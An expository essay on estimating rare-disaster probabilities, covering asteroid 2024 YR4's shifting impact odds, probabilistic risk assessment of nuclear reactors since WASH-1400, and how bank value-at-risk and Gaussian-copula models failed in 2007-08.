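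A simple formula shows why better data can first raise the probability and then make it collapse. Let *d* be the distance along the strip from the best estimate to the Earth, σ the standard error of that estimate, and *w* the width of the Earth as a target. If the errors follow a normal distribution and *w* is small compared with σ, then

P ≈ [*w* / (σ√(2π))] × exp(−*d*²/2σ²).

Suppose *w* is 16,000 km, slightly more than the Earth's diameter because gravity pulls in near misses, and *d* stays at 100,000 km. With a standard error of 1 million km, the chance of impact is 0.6 percent. Reducing the error to 100,000 km raises the chance to 3.9 percent, because the strip is shorter and the Earth takes up more of it. At 50,000 km the chance falls to 1.7 percent, and at 25,000 km it is below 0.01 percent, because the Earth lies beyond the end of the strip. The probability peaks when σ equals *d*.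 In practice the best estimate also moves as data come in, but ESA (2025) gave the same explanation for the rise in the real asteroid's impact probability.

An impact probability can be correct even when astronomers think it will probably rise. Suppose the chance is 0.8 percent today, and tomorrow's data have an 80 percent chance of raising it to 1 percent and a 20 percent chance of reducing it to zero. The weighted average of tomorrow's possible figures is still 0.8 percent. In January 2025, Farnocchia used simulated observations to estimate a 70 percent chance that the figure for 2024 YR4 would pass 1 percent. In early February he expected it to drop below 0.1 percent eventually, although in the worst case it could exceed 20 percent first.

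The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth passed 1 percent on 27 January. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that moonlight then prevented any observations between 9 and 15 February, while the asteroid faded beyond the reach of most telescopes. NASA's figure peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February, after two new position measurements. The next day, measurements from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved ESA's figure, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). By 24 February, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025) had put the chance at 1 in 26,000.

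Around 21 January the three centres disagreed, with estimates of 0.5, 0.99 and 0.89 percent. After they compared how they weighted observations and which ones they rejected, their estimates were closer, peaking at 3.1, 2.8 and 2.3 percent. Farnocchia's slides record a decision that all three should cross 1 percent at the same time, so their agreement was not entirely independent. The estimates from Japan's space agency are better evidence, because the agency used its own software and got similar but slightly lower figures throughout.

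### The possible Moon impact

Astronomers ruled out an Earth impact in February 2025, but an impact on the Moon in 2032 remained possible. In May 2025, new measurements from the James Webb Space Telescope put the chance at about 4 percent. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) obtained this figure by simulating about 10,000 possible orbits, 410 of which hit the Moon. By May 2025 the asteroid was too faint for ground-based telescopes and would remain so until 2028, but Webb observed it again on 18 and 26 February 2026.

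de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, give enough detail for a reader to check the result. On the axis they use to compare the predictions, the earlier data placed the asteroid 269,000 km from the Earth, with a standard error of 23,000 km. To hit the Moon, it had to be between 257,870 and 260,500 km away. A normal distribution gives a 4.2 percent chance of a position in that range, almost exactly the 4.3 percent that NASA (2026) had published. The new data moved the estimate to 280,610 km and reduced the standard error to 720 km. The nearest position that would hit the Moon is now 28 standard errors away.

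The asteroid should pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km. In *2024 YR4*, Deen and Lam (2026) found possible images of the asteroid from 2016 and calculated a distance of 22,001 km without using the Webb data. The images had not been confirmed when they wrote, but the two results differ by just over one standard error. Farnocchia (September 2026) reported in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* that the Webb data rule out an impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

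An asteroid with a 4 percent chance of hitting the Moon will usually miss, so a miss does not show that the figure was wrong. It is more useful to check whether the stated error was realistic. The new position was half a standard error from the old prediction, well within the range astronomers had given.

### How asteroids meet the six conditions

Asteroid impacts come close to meeting all six conditions. They repeat, and the process behind them is stable. Gravity accounts for nearly all of an asteroid's motion, and the main correction for a small body is the Yarkovsky effect, a weak push from the heat it radiates. de Wit and colleagues found that allowing for this effect would increase the uncertainty about one asteroid's position in 2032 by only 5 percent. Astronomers can also split the long-run impact rate into the number of asteroids and the chance that each one hits the Earth in a given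 year, and study the two separately.

There are plenty of data on how often small asteroids hit the Earth, but none for the largest. Scientists can still estimate the frequency of large impacts because a 10 km asteroid moves under the same physical laws as a 10-metre one, and astronomers can count large asteroids without waiting for them to hit. Observations of small impacts help check the estimates, and have already revealed a problem with those for bodies about 10 metres wide. Major warnings are too rare to provide a similar check. Borzych counts only two asteroids in 25 years that reached level 3 on the Torino scale, which rates impact threats from 0 to 10. They were 2024 YR4 and the much larger Apophis, which briefly had a 2.7 percent chance of impact in 2004. Both were false alarms, but two cases are too few to show whether asteroids given a 3 percent chance of impact hit the Earth 3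 percent of the time.

Although an asteroid cannot react to a forecast, people might deflect it. International guidelines recommend that space agencies start planning a deflection mission when an asteroid wider than 50 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting within 50 years. The asteroid 2024 YR4 met those criteria, but on 5 February 2025 the agencies' planning group decided to wait for more observations. Such a forecast gives the chance of impact if nobody intervenes, so if a spacecraft had deflected the asteroid, astronomers could not have used the miss to judge whether the original forecast was right. Unlike an attacker's response to a security estimate, deflection would make the disaster less likely.

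### From impacts to deaths

Estimates of the harm are much harder to defend than estimates of the impact rate. The best modern evidence comes from Chelyabinsk in Russia, where an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded in the air in 2013. Borzych reports an energy of about half a megaton of TNT, damage to more than 7,200 buildings and over 1,500 injuries. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) estimates that 2024 YR4 would have released about 6.5 megatons if it had hit the Moon, about 13 times as much as at Chelyabinsk. An impact on the Earth would have released somewhat more, because the Earth's stronger gravity would have sped the asteroid up more.

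The number of deaths would depend on where the asteroid struck as well as on the energy released. The same explosion might kill nobody over an ocean and a great many people over a city. With years of warning, a government could evacuate the area, so the death toll would also depend on whether it acted and whether people left. Those decisions cannot be predicted from the orbital calculations used to narrow down the location.

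Global effects are even less certain because nobody has observed an impact large enough to cause them. Researchers have to use physics to estimate how much dust and soot would reach the upper atmosphere and how long they would block sunlight. They then have to estimate how far harvests would fall and how countries would share the remaining food, which depends on politics and trade.

This uncertainty can outweigh any error in counting asteroids. Suppose experts know only that the smallest asteroid capable of causing a global famine is between 500 metres and 2 km wide. By the formula above, asteroids larger than 500 metres hit about every 190,000 years and those larger than 2 km about every 2.2 million years. The estimated chance of an impact that causes a global famine would then vary by a factor of more than 11, even if astronomers knew exactly how many asteroids of every size there were.

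## Nuclear reactor accidents: building a probability from parts

In the early 1970s, engineers estimating the chance of a meltdown at a commercial reactor had no past meltdowns to count. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay after the chain reaction stops, so it needs cooling even when the plant is shut down. If cooling fails for long enough, the core, which holds the fuel, melts and can release large amounts of radioactive material. The first official estimate came from a poll of experts. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission conducted the poll in 1957 and put the chance of a disastrous accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, but acknowledged that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

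By 1975, large American reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a core melt. By the rule of three, this shows only that each reactor's chance of a core melt is probably below 1.5 percent a year. The United States expected to have 100 reactors by about 1980, and at 1.5 percent a year they would average three core melts every two years.

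Engineers therefore tried to calculate the probability from the failure rates of a reactor's parts, a method now called probabilistic risk assessment. The first large-scale attempt was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often known by its report number, WASH-1400. It was a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had just taken over the regulation of American reactors. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, which took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

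### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with a fault and runs forward in time. At each branch, a safety system either works or fails. Suppose a large cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the emergency cooling system then fails one time in 1,000. That path leads to a core melt once in a million reactor-years. Suppose the plant also loses its outside power once in ten years, and all its backup cooling then fails one time in 100,000. That path adds another one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year. The total chance of a core melt is the sum of the chances for all such paths.

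A reactor's safety systems almost never have to work in a real accident, so it is hard to find the chance that a whole system fails. Engineers estimate it with a fault tree, which traces the system's failure back to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. They join these faults with "and" and "or". A pump fails to deliver water if its motor breaks or a valve sticks, and a system with two pumps fails if the first pump and the second pump both fail. Pumps and valves are common in industry, so there are records of how often they break. Rasmussen's team combined such records with estimates of how often operators and maintenance workers make mistakes.

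For example, suppose a cooling system has two pumps and needs only one. Each pump fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose both pumps draw electricity from one supply, which fails one time in 1,000. The chance of losing all cooling is then

0.001 + (0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0011, or about one in 900.

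The chance of failure is now 0.0011, 11 times as high as before, and the power supply accounts for about nine-tenths of it. Adding a third pump would reduce the chance only to 0.0010, while giving each of the two pumps its own independent supply would reduce it to about 0.00012. Losing both pumps because they share a supply is a common-cause failure. The fault tree is useful here because it shows that the engineer should buy a second power supply rather than a third pump.

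But the tree helps only if someone has included the shared cause. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned electrical cables and disabled safety systems that were supposed to be independent. The builders had broken rules that required cables to be kept apart to prevent a single fire from doing this. After five and a half hours, the only water still reaching the reactor came from a small pump meant for another purpose. Workers repaired the relief valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

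### The estimate and its reception

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, uncertain by a factor of five either way. For 100 reactors, that is one core melt every 200 years. Most core melts would kill nobody, because the containment building would hold back much of the radioactive material. The team estimated that, among 100 reactors, an accident killing at least 1,000 people soon afterwards would happen once in a million years, the same rate it gave for a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American city.

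The report's executive summary compared these risks with those of fires, air crashes and hurricanes. According to a later NRC history, the summary presented the probabilities so confidently that it hid how uncertain they were. After Morris Udall, a congressman who chaired a committee overseeing nuclear power, raised doubts, the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged that the method was sound and the NRC should use it more widely. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were much too narrow.

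One calculation shows why. Control rods stop the chain reaction when they enter the core, and the team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about one time in 10,000. If rods fail independently, the chance for all three is

(10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹².

If one rod failure in 100 has a cause that disables all three, the chance is

10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶.

The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took the geometric mean, √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The ordinary average of the same two numbers is about one in two million, 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the team's procedure "boggles the mind". The lower bound assumes that common-cause failures never happen, and there is no evidence for choosing one kind of average over the other.

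The available data pointed to a higher risk of failed shutdowns than the team had estimated. NRC staff knew of one failure in 659 reactor-years of experience, when a shutdown system at an American-designed reactor in Germany failed a test. If such a fault goes unnoticed for two weeks on average, the system will be out of order about 0.006 percent of the time, which is four or five times the team's estimate of the chance that it would fail when needed.

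The treatment of the Browns Ferry fire had a different flaw. Four relief valves stopped working after five and a half hours, and an earlier failure would have been more dangerous. The team assumed that valves fail at random at a constant rate, used five and a half hours as the average time to failure, and calculated a 63 percent chance that these valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the valves had stopped because they shared a tank of compressed air and it had run out. By the team's reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank of petrol would have roughly a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

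The reviewers found some errors that understated the risk and others that overstated it. Rasmussen's team had examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others, some of which lacked a device that cut the calculated risk of one type of accident by a factor of ten. The reviewers also doubted the conclusion that fires and earthquakes contributed almost nothing to the risk. But the team had also given operators little credit for improvising, which had saved Browns Ferry, and this made the estimated risk too high.

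Industry reviewers agreed that the error bounds were too narrow but thought the estimate was pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the average was probably 12 times too high and the error bounds too narrow by a factor of 13.

The width of the bounds also affects how many accidents to expect. Rasmussen's team reported medians, so the true value was as likely to lie above the figure as below it. For the log-normal distributions the team used,

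mean = median × exp(σ²/2), with σ = ln(*F*)/1.645,

where *F* is the factor between the median and the 95th percentile. When *F* is 5, a median of one in 20,000 implies a mean of about one in 12,000. If *F* were 20, the mean would be about one in 3,800. The expected number of accidents depends on the mean, so a regulator who accepts the central estimate but doubts its precision should expect more accidents.

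The reviewers also disagreed about what the method could ever show. Frank von Hippel of Princeton University doubted that anyone could use it to show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was far below the limit set by operating experience. The other reviewers were divided on how much an overlooked accident might add to the total. Some thought it would multiply the total by a small factor at most, because several hundred reactor-years of operation would probably have produced warnings of anything worse.

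The report also did badly on the most basic requirement of a defensible estimate, which is that others can inspect it. It was nearly a foot thick, and the reviewers found its calculations very hard to follow. They still traced the control-rod figure to its assumptions and showed that the figure was indefensible, which nobody could have done with the expert poll of 1957.

### What the regulator did next

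In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. The agency's chairman told Congress that the NRC no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable, but that it supported wider use of the method (Hendrie, 1979). NRC staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape. Operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had concluded that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error were important sources of risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this conclusion. The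 NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) describes the accident as rescuing the study from irrelevance.

The NRC later replaced the study with a more thorough one, NUREG-1150, which covered five plants, including the two that Rasmussen's team had examined. The NRC expected the results to play a significant role in its policy on severe accidents, so in 1989 it appointed a committee of American and foreign experts to review them. The final version, published in 1990, gave a separate distribution for each plant, which showed differences that a single figure for all American reactors would have hidden. For accidents that begin with a fault inside the plant, the average chance of core damage ranged from about one in 250,000 per year at Grand Gulf in Mississippi to about one in 3,000 per year at Zion in Illinois.

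Earthquakes remained much harder to assess. For Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the analysts used two expert assessments of how often strong earthquakes would shake the site. The average chance of core damage differed by a factor of about 25 between the two, even though the model of the plant was the same.

### Predictions and experience

Commercial reactors worldwide have now run for a little more than 20,000 reactor-years. In that time, three accidents have severely damaged the cores of five reactors: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011.

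| Way of counting | Number | Approximate reactor-years | Average rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Damaged reactors worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

At a rate of one in 20,000, about one reactor would have been damaged by now. The rate of one in 4,000 is at the edge of the range Rasmussen's team gave. This count leaves out smaller accidents, such as the 1966 accident at the Fermi 1 prototype near Detroit, where a small part of the fuel melted.

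Whether Fukushima counts as one event or three depends on the question. An insurer who pays for each ruined reactor should count three, and so should anyone calculating the average chance that a given reactor melts down. But the three meltdowns are not independent evidence, because they shared a cause. The earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami then flooded its backup generators, so all three reactors lost cooling. If each reactor instead had an independent one in 20,000 chance of melting down in a given year, the chance of all three melting down in the same year would be one in 8 trillion.

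Counting three accidents is therefore safer when judging how much can be inferred from the record. If the true rate were the 1975 figure of one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, there would still be an 8 percent chance of three or more accidents in the 20,000 reactor-years so far. The standard 95 percent interval for the accident rate runs from about one in 32,000 reactor-years to one in 2,300. So the record does not rule out the 1975 figure, although it suggests that the true rate was higher.

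These calculations treat all reactors as one reference class, which is hard to justify. Chernobyl's reactor could gain power as its cooling water turned to steam, and it had no full containment building. Rasmussen's team never claimed to cover that design. But excluding Chernobyl means also excluding the years that similar reactors ran without an accident. Fukushima's reactors were of the same general type as Peach Bottom's, so the two plants would share a reference class based on design, but not one based on flood risk, because Peach Bottom stands beside a river in Pennsylvania, where a tsunami cannot reach it.

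Reactors have also changed over time. Two of the three accidents happened in roughly the first 4,000 reactor-years, and only one in the 16,000 since. Reactors may well have become safer, but even at a constant accident rate, there would be about a 10 percent chance that at least two of the three accidents would fall in the first fifth of the record.

### Learning from near misses

Meltdowns are so rare that regulators need another way to check their estimates. Lewis and colleagues had recommended studying precursors, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Plants already had to report equipment failures and other unusual events. For each serious one, analysts take the failures that occurred as given and use an event tree to estimate the chance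 that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. They call this the conditional core damage probability.

Suppose that ten events occurred in 400 reactor-years, and that in each one the remaining safeguards had a one in 100 chance of failing. These chances add up to 0.1 expected core melts, or one in 4,000 per reactor-year. This gives an estimate even if no core has melted.

*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) applied the method to American reactors from 1969 to 1979. According to the report's Oak Ridge National Laboratory abstract, analysts screened summaries of 19,400 event reports and reviewed a selection in detail, which yielded 169 events, 52 of which they judged significant. The NRC summarised the resulting estimate as 1.7 to 4.5 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or between one in 590 reactor-years and one in 220. This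 was 34 to 90 times the rate that Rasmussen's team had estimated.

The report was controversial because its estimate was so high. The estimate included Three Mile Island itself, so it did not independently predict that accident. The other major contributors were the Browns Ferry fire and an incident at Rancho Seco in California, where the control room lost many of its instruments. An estimate that depends on so few events can change a lot when analysts reassess one of them.

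A longer record has the same weakness. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that analysts evaluated 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005. Of these, 262 had more than a one in a million chance of leading to core damage, 26 more than one in 1,000, and three more than one in ten. If each event had only the minimum chance for its category, those three would account for 84 percent of the summed probability.

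Precursors are more informative about trends and about particular systems. The NRC interpreted the data as showing that the chance of core damage fell substantially after the 1970s. Reports from 1984 to 1996 included an average of about four precursors a year involving the backup pumps that feed water to one common type of reactor. The NRC (1998) reported none in 1997. If the average were still four, the chance of a year with none would be about 2 percent. The NRC also found that the pattern of precursors at boiling-water reactors, the other common type, was consistent with the risk assessments for those plants. This agreement is only partly independent evidence, because analysts use the same kind of event tree in the risk assessments and in estimating what would have followed each precursor.

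### Poor totals, useful models

On one reading of this history, probabilistic risk assessment failed at its original purpose. Some officials had wanted a number that would prove reactors safe, but the NRC disowned the resulting estimate within four years. Fire was not among the important causes in the calculation, and the calculated rate was probably too low.

On the other reading, the total was the least useful part. The largest contributor to the core-melt estimate for one of the two reactors was a problem with check valves, which are supposed to let water flow only one way. A regulator could see that the valves needed attention without knowing whether the total was one in 20,000 or one in 4,000. Engineers had dealt with the problem in the affected reactors by the time Lewis and colleagues reported.

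Comparisons are also less sensitive to error than totals. If analysts have underestimated every pump's failure rate by a factor of three, two designs that each depend on a single pump will both look too safe, but their ranking will stay the same. The ranking becomes unreliable when the error affects only one design, such as when analysts have left out a fire hazard at one plant. The NRC now combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement when it regulates reactors.

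The two readings are compatible. The trees let engineers inspect the reasoning and improve the plants, but the total probability depended on common causes and missing paths that nobody could estimate well. Each repair also changed the probability, so the old total went out of date sooner when the method worked well.

The method works as well as it does because engineers can largely specify in advance how a reactor can fail. Almost all of its radioactive material is in the fuel, which has to overheat before it can release large amounts, and physicists know how that happens. Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can bound the failure modes of general-purpose AI systems in this way. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adds that analysts cannot easily divide a modern AI system into parts with known failure rates, and that the system may fail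 in ways missing from their diagrams. The paper therefore proposes broad bands of likelihood instead of precise probabilities.

Reactor engineers also missed some ways a reactor could fail, but the Browns Ferry fire and the Fukushima tsunami both threatened reactor cores by disabling their cooling. An independent source of cooling water protects against many causes, including some that nobody has thought of. There is no known physical step, comparable to loss of cooling, that every catastrophe from general-purpose AI would have to involve.

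## Bank losses in 2007 and 2008: plentiful data, fat tails and correlated extremes

Banks have plenty of data on trading losses, unlike reactor engineers, who had almost no accidents to count. A large bank works out its gains and losses at the end of each trading day, about 250 times a year, and can look up decades of market prices. By 2007, banks had used these data for more than ten years to estimate how much they might lose in a day. When the American housing market declined, several banks repeatedly lost more than they had estimated.

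### Value-at-risk

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a bank expects not to exceed on a stated share of days, usually 95 or 99 percent. If a bank's 99 percent VaR is $23 million, it expects to lose more than that on one trading day in 100.

The simplest way to calculate VaR is to assume that daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution. Suppose they have a standard deviation of $10 million and an average close to zero. In a normal distribution, 1 percent of outcomes lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so

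VaR = 2.33 × $10 million = $23.3 million.

Many banks prefer historical simulation, which applies past price changes to the positions they hold now. Suppose a bank holds $600 million of shares and $400 million of bonds. If shares fell by 3 percent and bonds rose by 1 percent on some past day, the same changes today would lose the bank $18 million on shares and earn it $4 million on bonds, a net loss of $14 million. The bank repeats this calculation for each of the last 1,000 trading days and ranks the results. The tenth-worst loss is roughly its 99 percent VaR. This method doesn't assume that price changes follow a normal distribution, but it leaves out any price change that didn't occur in those 1,000 days.

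Banks check, or backtest, VaR by counting exceptions, the days when they lost more than that day's VaR. A correct 99 percent VaR gives an average of 2.5 exceptions a year. If exceptions are independent, five or more will occur by chance in about 11 percent of years, and ten or more in about 0.03 percent.

### Too few exceptions, then too many

The Swiss bank UBS had 29 exceptions in 2007, which it reported as its first since 1998. It had another 50 in 2008, according to its *Registration Document*.

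The years without exceptions were already a sign that UBS's VaR was wrong. A correct VaR would have produced about 20 exceptions in eight years, and the chance of it producing none is about one in 500 million. UBS's VaR was therefore too high for normal markets, and it was then much too low for the crisis.

*VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* reported that other banks also had more exceptions in the third quarter of 2007 than earlier that year, but the banks did not all use the same confidence level. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a correct VaR should produce, on average, about three exceptions at the 95 percent level and fewer than one at the 99 percent level.

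| Bank | Confidence level | Expected exceptions | Reported exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 3 | 3 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 3 | 5 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 3 | 10 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 0.6 | 7 |
| UBS | 99% | 0.6 | 16 |

Lehman Brothers had exactly as many exceptions as a correct VaR would be expected to produce, and it went bankrupt about a year later. Backtesting checks only a bank's estimate of its daily trading losses, and a bank can fail for other reasons.

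O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied daily figures that five large American banks gave the Federal Reserve. Before June 2007, most of the banks had almost no exceptions, and their average VaR was roughly twice as large as it needed to be. After that, three banks had exceptions on 2.7 to 4 percent of days, and the other two on 5 and 10 percent. Over the whole period, the exception rates of four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1 percent, so a regulator who looked only at the long-run average would have approved of those four, even though almost all the exceptions came during the crisis.

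A bank can have many exceptions just because its estimate of volatility is out of date. Suppose daily results do follow a normal distribution, but their standard deviation doubles while VaR stays the same. The old threshold is then 1.16 standard deviations from the average, and losses will exceed it on about 12 percent of days, or 31 times a year. UBS calculated VaR from five years of prices, so a few turbulent weeks were a small part of its data.

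O'Brien and Szerszen tested this explanation by calculating a different VaR from each bank's own past results, using a model that raises its volatility estimate soon after large gains or losses. Losses still exceeded this VaR too often during the crisis, but the exceptions no longer came in clusters. Faster updating therefore solved part of the problem, and the rest could come from the shape of the distribution or from volatility that rose faster than the model's estimate.

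### Fat tails

By August 2007, a Goldman Sachs hedge fund had lost 27 percent of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, Goldman's chief financial officer, said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated that, under a normal distribution, a 25-standard-deviation loss should occur on one day in about 10¹³⁵ years, and a loss of eight standard deviations less than once in the history of the universe.

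Market returns have fat tails, which means that extreme outcomes are far more likely than under a normal distribution. One common alternative is the Student t distribution, whose tails become fatter as a parameter called the degrees of freedom becomes smaller. With three degrees of freedom, the chance of a loss of more than *k* standard deviations is

P = 1/2 − (1/π) × [arctan *k* + *k*/(1 + *k*²)].

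For *k* = 4 this is 0.0031, or one day in 324. The table compares the two distributions when both have the same variance, assuming 250 trading days a year.

| Daily loss, in standard deviations | Normal distribution | Student t, three degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Once in 3 years | Once in 7 months |
| 4 | Once in 126 years | Once in 1.3 years |
| 5 | Once in 14,000 years | Once in 2.5 years |
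| 10 | Once in 5 × 10²⁰ years | Once in 19 years |
| 25 | Once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | Once in 295 years |

Dowd and colleagues dismissed fat tails as irrelevant, arguing that making the loss 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely would still leave it practically impossible. The last row of the table shows that fat tails do matter for a single day. But Viniar described several such days in a row, and if days were independent, even the Student t distribution would give two in a row only once in about 22 million years. It is much more likely that the standard deviation had risen and the bank was still measuring losses against the old one. If volatility had risen fivefold, for example, a loss of 25 old standard deviations would be only five new ones.

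Backtesting is bad at detecting fat tails. Suppose a bank assumes a normal distribution when its results follow the Student t in the table. It will have about 3.4 exceptions a year at the 99 percent level instead of 2.5, a difference too small to detect in one year's results. Yet losses of four standard deviations will be nearly 100 times as common as the bank believes.

A model that wrongly assumes normal returns can still give an accurate VaR at the 95 percent level. In *Evaluating the RiskMetrics Methodology in Measuring Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Financial Markets*, Pafka and Kondor tested a popular J. P. Morgan system that made this assumption. They used data from 1996 to 2000 for the 30 shares in the Dow Jones index. Losses exceeded the 95 percent VaR on 4.7 percent of days, close to the correct 5 percent, but exceeded the 99 percent VaR on 1.4 percent of days instead of 1 percent.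 This can happen because the normal distribution and a fat-tailed one have similar 5 percent points but differ further into the tail. A good result at 95 percent is therefore weak evidence about the model's accuracy at 99 percent, and weaker still about its accuracy for a loss that could ruin the bank.

### Estimating the tail

In the Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, doubling a large loss makes it about eight (2³) times as rare. The power, here 3, is called the tail exponent, and a smaller exponent means a fatter tail.

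Extreme value theory gives a way to estimate the exponent without knowing the shape of the whole distribution. An analyst chooses a high threshold and studies only the losses beyond it. For a wide range of distributions, the amount *y* by which these losses exceed a high enough threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > *y*) ≈ (1 + ξ*y*/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β is the scale of the excess losses and ξ describes how slowly they become rarer as they get larger. If ξ is positive, the tail exponent is 1/ξ. An analyst fits both parameters to the data and uses the formula to estimate the chance of losses larger than any in the record.

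The difficulty is that most of the data are from ordinary days. Suppose a bank has 1,000 daily results and sets the threshold so that the worst 5 percent lie beyond it. That leaves 50 losses. If the tail follows a simple power law with an estimated exponent of 3, the standard error is about

3/√50 = 0.42,

which gives a 95 percent interval from 2.2 to 3.8. Losses pass the threshold 12.5 times a year, so a loss ten times as large as the threshold could happen once in 12 years or once in 540. A higher threshold would leave even fewer losses, while a lower one would bring in ordinary days to which the theory doesn't apply. The calculation also treats the 50 losses as independent. If most of them came from two or three episodes of panic, the bank knows less than the interval suggests.

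### Losses that arrive together

A bank's total risk depends on whether its losses happen at the same time. Suppose two trading desks each have results with a standard deviation of $10 million. If the results are independent, the standard deviation of the total is $14.1 million, because some of one desk's losses coincide with the other's gains. If the results always move together, the standard deviation of the total is $20 million.

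A single correlation does not determine how assets behave together on the worst days. Tail dependence is the tendency of extreme outcomes in different quantities to occur together. On some share of the days when one asset has a very bad result, another asset has an equally rare bad result. The coefficient of tail dependence is the value this share approaches as the threshold for "very bad" becomes more extreme.

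A copula is a formula that joins separate distributions into a joint one. The Gaussian copula joins them in the way that correlated normal variables are joined, and its coefficient of tail dependence is zero for any correlation below 1. The Student t copula allows extremes to arrive together. This is how the two compare for a correlation of 0.5, with three degrees of freedom for the Student t:

- Under the Gaussian copula, when one asset has a one-in-20 bad day, the other also has one 24 percent of the time. For one-in-100 days the figure is 13 percent, for one-in-1,000 days it is 5 percent, and it keeps falling towards zero.
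- Under the Student t copula, the figure levels off at about 31 percent, however extreme the day.

In 2000, the quantitative analyst David Li proposed using copulas to model defaults, and the Gaussian copula became a standard tool for valuing securities made from many loans. A security made from mortgages divides the borrowers' payments among several groups of investors. Junior investors take the first losses, and senior investors lose money only after the junior investors have nothing left. Banks then bought the riskier slices of many mortgage securities, pooled them and divided the payments again to create collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Rating agencies gave the senior slices of many CDOs their highest grade, AAA.

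The safety of a senior slice depends heavily on the assumed correlation. Take a very large pool in which each mortgage has a 5 percent chance of default, and suppose that senior investors lose money only if more than 20 percent default. In a standard version of the Gaussian model, the chance of this is

P = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(*x*)) / √ρ],

where *p* is each mortgage's chance of default, *x* is the share that must default, ρ is the correlation and Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution below *z*. With a correlation of 0.05, senior investors lose money one time in 8,800. With a correlation of 0.3, they lose money one time in 23. The expected number of defaults is the same in both cases, but in the second they are more likely to come all at once.

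The rating agency Standard & Poor's had given AAA-rated CDOs a 0.12 percent chance of defaulting within five years. About 28 percent of them defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate, according to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). These defaults shared a cause, much as the three meltdowns at Fukushima did, so they were not independent tests of the prediction. But 0.12 percent could be right as a long-run average only if a crash this bad happened no more than about once in 1,200 years.

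The Gaussian copula was only part of the problem. The model could have produced large losses with a higher correlation or a higher chance of default for each mortgage. If that chance rises from 5 to 20 percent in the example above, senior investors lose money 46 percent of the time, even with a correlation of 0.05. Replacing the copula would not have helped much if analysts kept using default rates from a housing boom.

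### How the market changed

Those default rates came from a period when house prices were mostly rising. A borrower who could not keep up payments could often sell the house for more than the debt, or take out a new loan against its higher value. When prices fell, many borrowers lost both options at the same time. The mortgages still looked like the ones in the data, but the process that led to default had changed, so the condition of a stable mechanism no longer held.

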